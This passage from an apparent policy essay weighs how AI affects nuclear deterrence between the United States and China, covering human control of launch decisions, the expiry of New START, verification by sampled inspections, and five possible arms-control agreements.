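The lagging state, too, could keep its promises and still adopt a riskier nuclear posture, because the promises clearly exclude only a fully automated launch. Under launch on warning, a president still decides, though perhaps in five minutes and because of a faulty sensor, and under pre-delegation an officer decides. Even Perimeter, if Yarynich described it correctly, leaves the final step to people in a bunker.

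That is still worth excluding, because a person can doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did. But governments haven't agreed on what human control requires. In the US Defense Department's terms, a person "in the loop" must select and authorise each target, while a person "on the loop" can only intervene to stop the machine. Su and colleagues find in their SIPRI report that national positions and definitions remain unclear. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* points out that autonomous weapons and AI that advises commanders have received less diplomatic attention.

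Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants independent audits and regular reports by military officials. An audit would make human control more credible, but it could also reveal to a rival how the command system works. A government might accept only auditors from its own country, whose findings would do little to reassure the rival.

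### New START and the cost of transparency

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so much of the transparency the treaty provided was gone before it expired. Moscow offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*.

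American officials want China in any replacement treaty. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls such talks neither fair nor realistic at this stage. China could have other reasons to refuse, including a wish to finish its build-up. But transparency is more dangerous for a state with a small arsenal. If information disclosed under a treaty helped an attacker destroy 50 missiles, a state with 500 would still have 450, while a state with 60 would have ten.

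AI makes disclosure riskier, because a rival can combine the disclosed information with years of satellite images. It might also use photographs from an inspection to train software to recognise a launcher. New START barred each side from using concealment to impede verification, but a state that fears AI-assisted tracking wants to conceal as much as it can. If China declared which of its silos held missiles, it would reveal what an attacker would be using AI to find out.

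Sampling could reduce this drawback. Suppose China declared 100 missiles in its 320 silos without saying which silos held them, and inspectors opened 32 silos chosen at random. They should find about ten missiles if the declaration was true, and about 20 if China had secretly filled 200 silos. The inspection would catch a large violation while exposing only about a tenth of the declared force, and China could move those missiles afterwards. This works for silos because inspectors can count them, but mobile launchers are harder to sample because inspectors searching the countryside at random would learn where crews like to hide.

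The United States and China may want different things from arms control. Both used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" after their May 2026 summit in Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that Washington mainly wanted to keep competition manageable, while Beijing also meant the phrase to include respect for its "core interests". For China, the phrase therefore covers disputes that a limit on missiles would not settle.

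### Agreements that would address the fear

Five kinds of agreement would come closer to what a lagging state fears, and they differ greatly in cost.

| Proposal | What the leading state gives up | What the lagging state gains | How rivals could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on tracking submarines and mobile launchers** | Its best chance of destroying missiles before launch | Confidence that enough missiles would survive | Watch agreed areas for ships, drones and sensors |
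| **No attacks on nuclear command systems** | Attacks on leaders, and on some radars and satellites useful in a conventional war | Less need for pre-delegation or automated launch | Observe physical damage; hidden malware could go unnoticed |
| **Missile-launch notification** | Secrecy about the timing of tests | Fewer false alarms | Compare notices with launches seen by radar and satellites |
| **Incident channel** | Very little | A quick way to ask whether an act was deliberate | Make regular test calls; answers could still be false |
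| **Move away from launch on warning** | Rapid launch of its silo-based missiles | A lower risk that its rival launches by mistake | Inspect physical barriers to rapid launch |

Limits on tracking address the problem most directly. The leading state might agree to keep anti-submarine ships and underwater drones out of a rival's bastion, the waters where its missile submarines patrol, and to keep surveillance drones away from the bases of its mobile launchers. Covering a bastion would take hundreds of sensors, and the rival's patrols would have a fair chance of noticing them. Limits on attack submarines would be harder to verify, because the rival would have to detect the submarines to know of a violation.

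Satellites are even harder to restrict. They pass over every country and also help to verify treaties, so banning them from imaging launchers would make other agreements harder to check. No one can inspect every computer that a state might use to analyse the images. A limit on tracking could therefore slow a disarming strike by keeping the necessary drones and sensors far away, but it could not guarantee that launchers stayed hidden.

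Besides losing a nuclear option, the United States would have to stop hunting conventional DF-26 missiles near any bases they share with nuclear ones. These conventional missiles threaten U.S. ships and airfields. China could exploit such a rule by moving more conventional missiles into the protected areas.

**A promise not to attack nuclear command systems** would ease the fear of decapitation that led to Perimeter. A partial precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The two countries exchange lists of these sites every January. A similar list of secret command posts would show an attacker where to aim, so a safer version might list only the satellites and radars that rivals already know about.

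The promise would be hardest to keep in a war. Kimball writes that India used AI-enabled autonomous weapons against nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan. India's strike on Nur Khan air base is better documented, but India may not have meant it as an attack on Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. In the cyber war game, most teams that could hack the neighbour's nuclear command did so in the second crisis. A government that had already planted malware would be similarly tempted to use it, despite any agreement it had signed.

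**Launch notification** is much easier to verify, since a large missile launch is hard to hide. The United States and Russia, Russia and China, and India and Pakistan have all made such agreements. But a notice has to reach the radar crews. Norway had told Russia about its research rocket before the 1995 alert, but the crews never received the message. Notification would make peacetime safer, but it would not protect missiles from attack.

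**Incident channels** have the most political support. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US-China dialogue to cover testing of advanced models, prevent misunderstandings, and include a direct channel for serious incidents. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that the details were still unsettled when the leaders arrived in Shenzhen.

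Such a channel might help in a case like the one in which false AI-generated intelligence led to preparations to intercept a Chinese ship. It would be more useful if it connected military commands and both sides agreed to report AI errors near nuclear forces. It would also depend on both sides answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

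**Moving away from launch on warning**, which Kimball also recommends, would lower the risk of accidental war on both sides. But it would be riskier for the lagging state than for the United States, which can rely on its submarines. A quick launch may be the lagging state's only way to save most of its missiles from an attack. If so, it would be unwise to give up that option before it had more survivable forces.

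Inspectors could check physical changes that delay a launch, such as heavy covers over silos or warheads stored away from missiles, but they cannot check a president's intention to wait. These changes would take hours to reverse, but in a crisis each side might rush to reverse its own before the other did.

The United States could therefore lower its alert levels first and offer limits on tracking before asking China to accept the same delay. Launch notification and incident channels are easier to agree on, but they don't make a lagging state's missiles any safer from attack.

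### The case for keeping the lead

Trump and Bessent oppose giving up the United States' advantage. Bessent told CNBC that the country "must stay ahead" because, he said, Chinese models are dangerous and American laboratories provide the best defence against them. He saw no conflict between staying ahead and keeping military action under human control, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted by Global Times, is more critical, concluding that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

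The military arguments for keeping the lead are stronger. If nobody can verify a limit on software, only the honest side will observe it. Being able to destroy some enemy missiles might save millions of lives in a nuclear war and make American promises to defend allies more believable. A rival that expects to lose may also be more cautious about starting a conventional war. On this view, the United States should deter China by staying stronger rather than reassure it by holding back.

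The argument about verification is the hardest to answer, and it is a good reason to start with limits on visible equipment. The argument about saving lives depends on the attack working, but if a lagging state launches on warning, the missiles the leading state hoped to destroy may already be in the air.

The leading state also risks less through restraint. As in the earlier stag hunt, a state whose missiles would probably survive anyway needs much less trust to hold back than one that could lose its deterrent. This reasoning fails if leaders value the ability to disarm their rival more than mutual restraint.

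Bessent's argument is also compatible with limits on how the United States uses its lead in AI. Better American AI can protect American networks from Chinese cyberattacks without tracking Chinese submarines. The United States could stay ahead in AI and still keep its underwater drones out of China's submarine bastions. The deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would not allow this, because it targets the lead itself.
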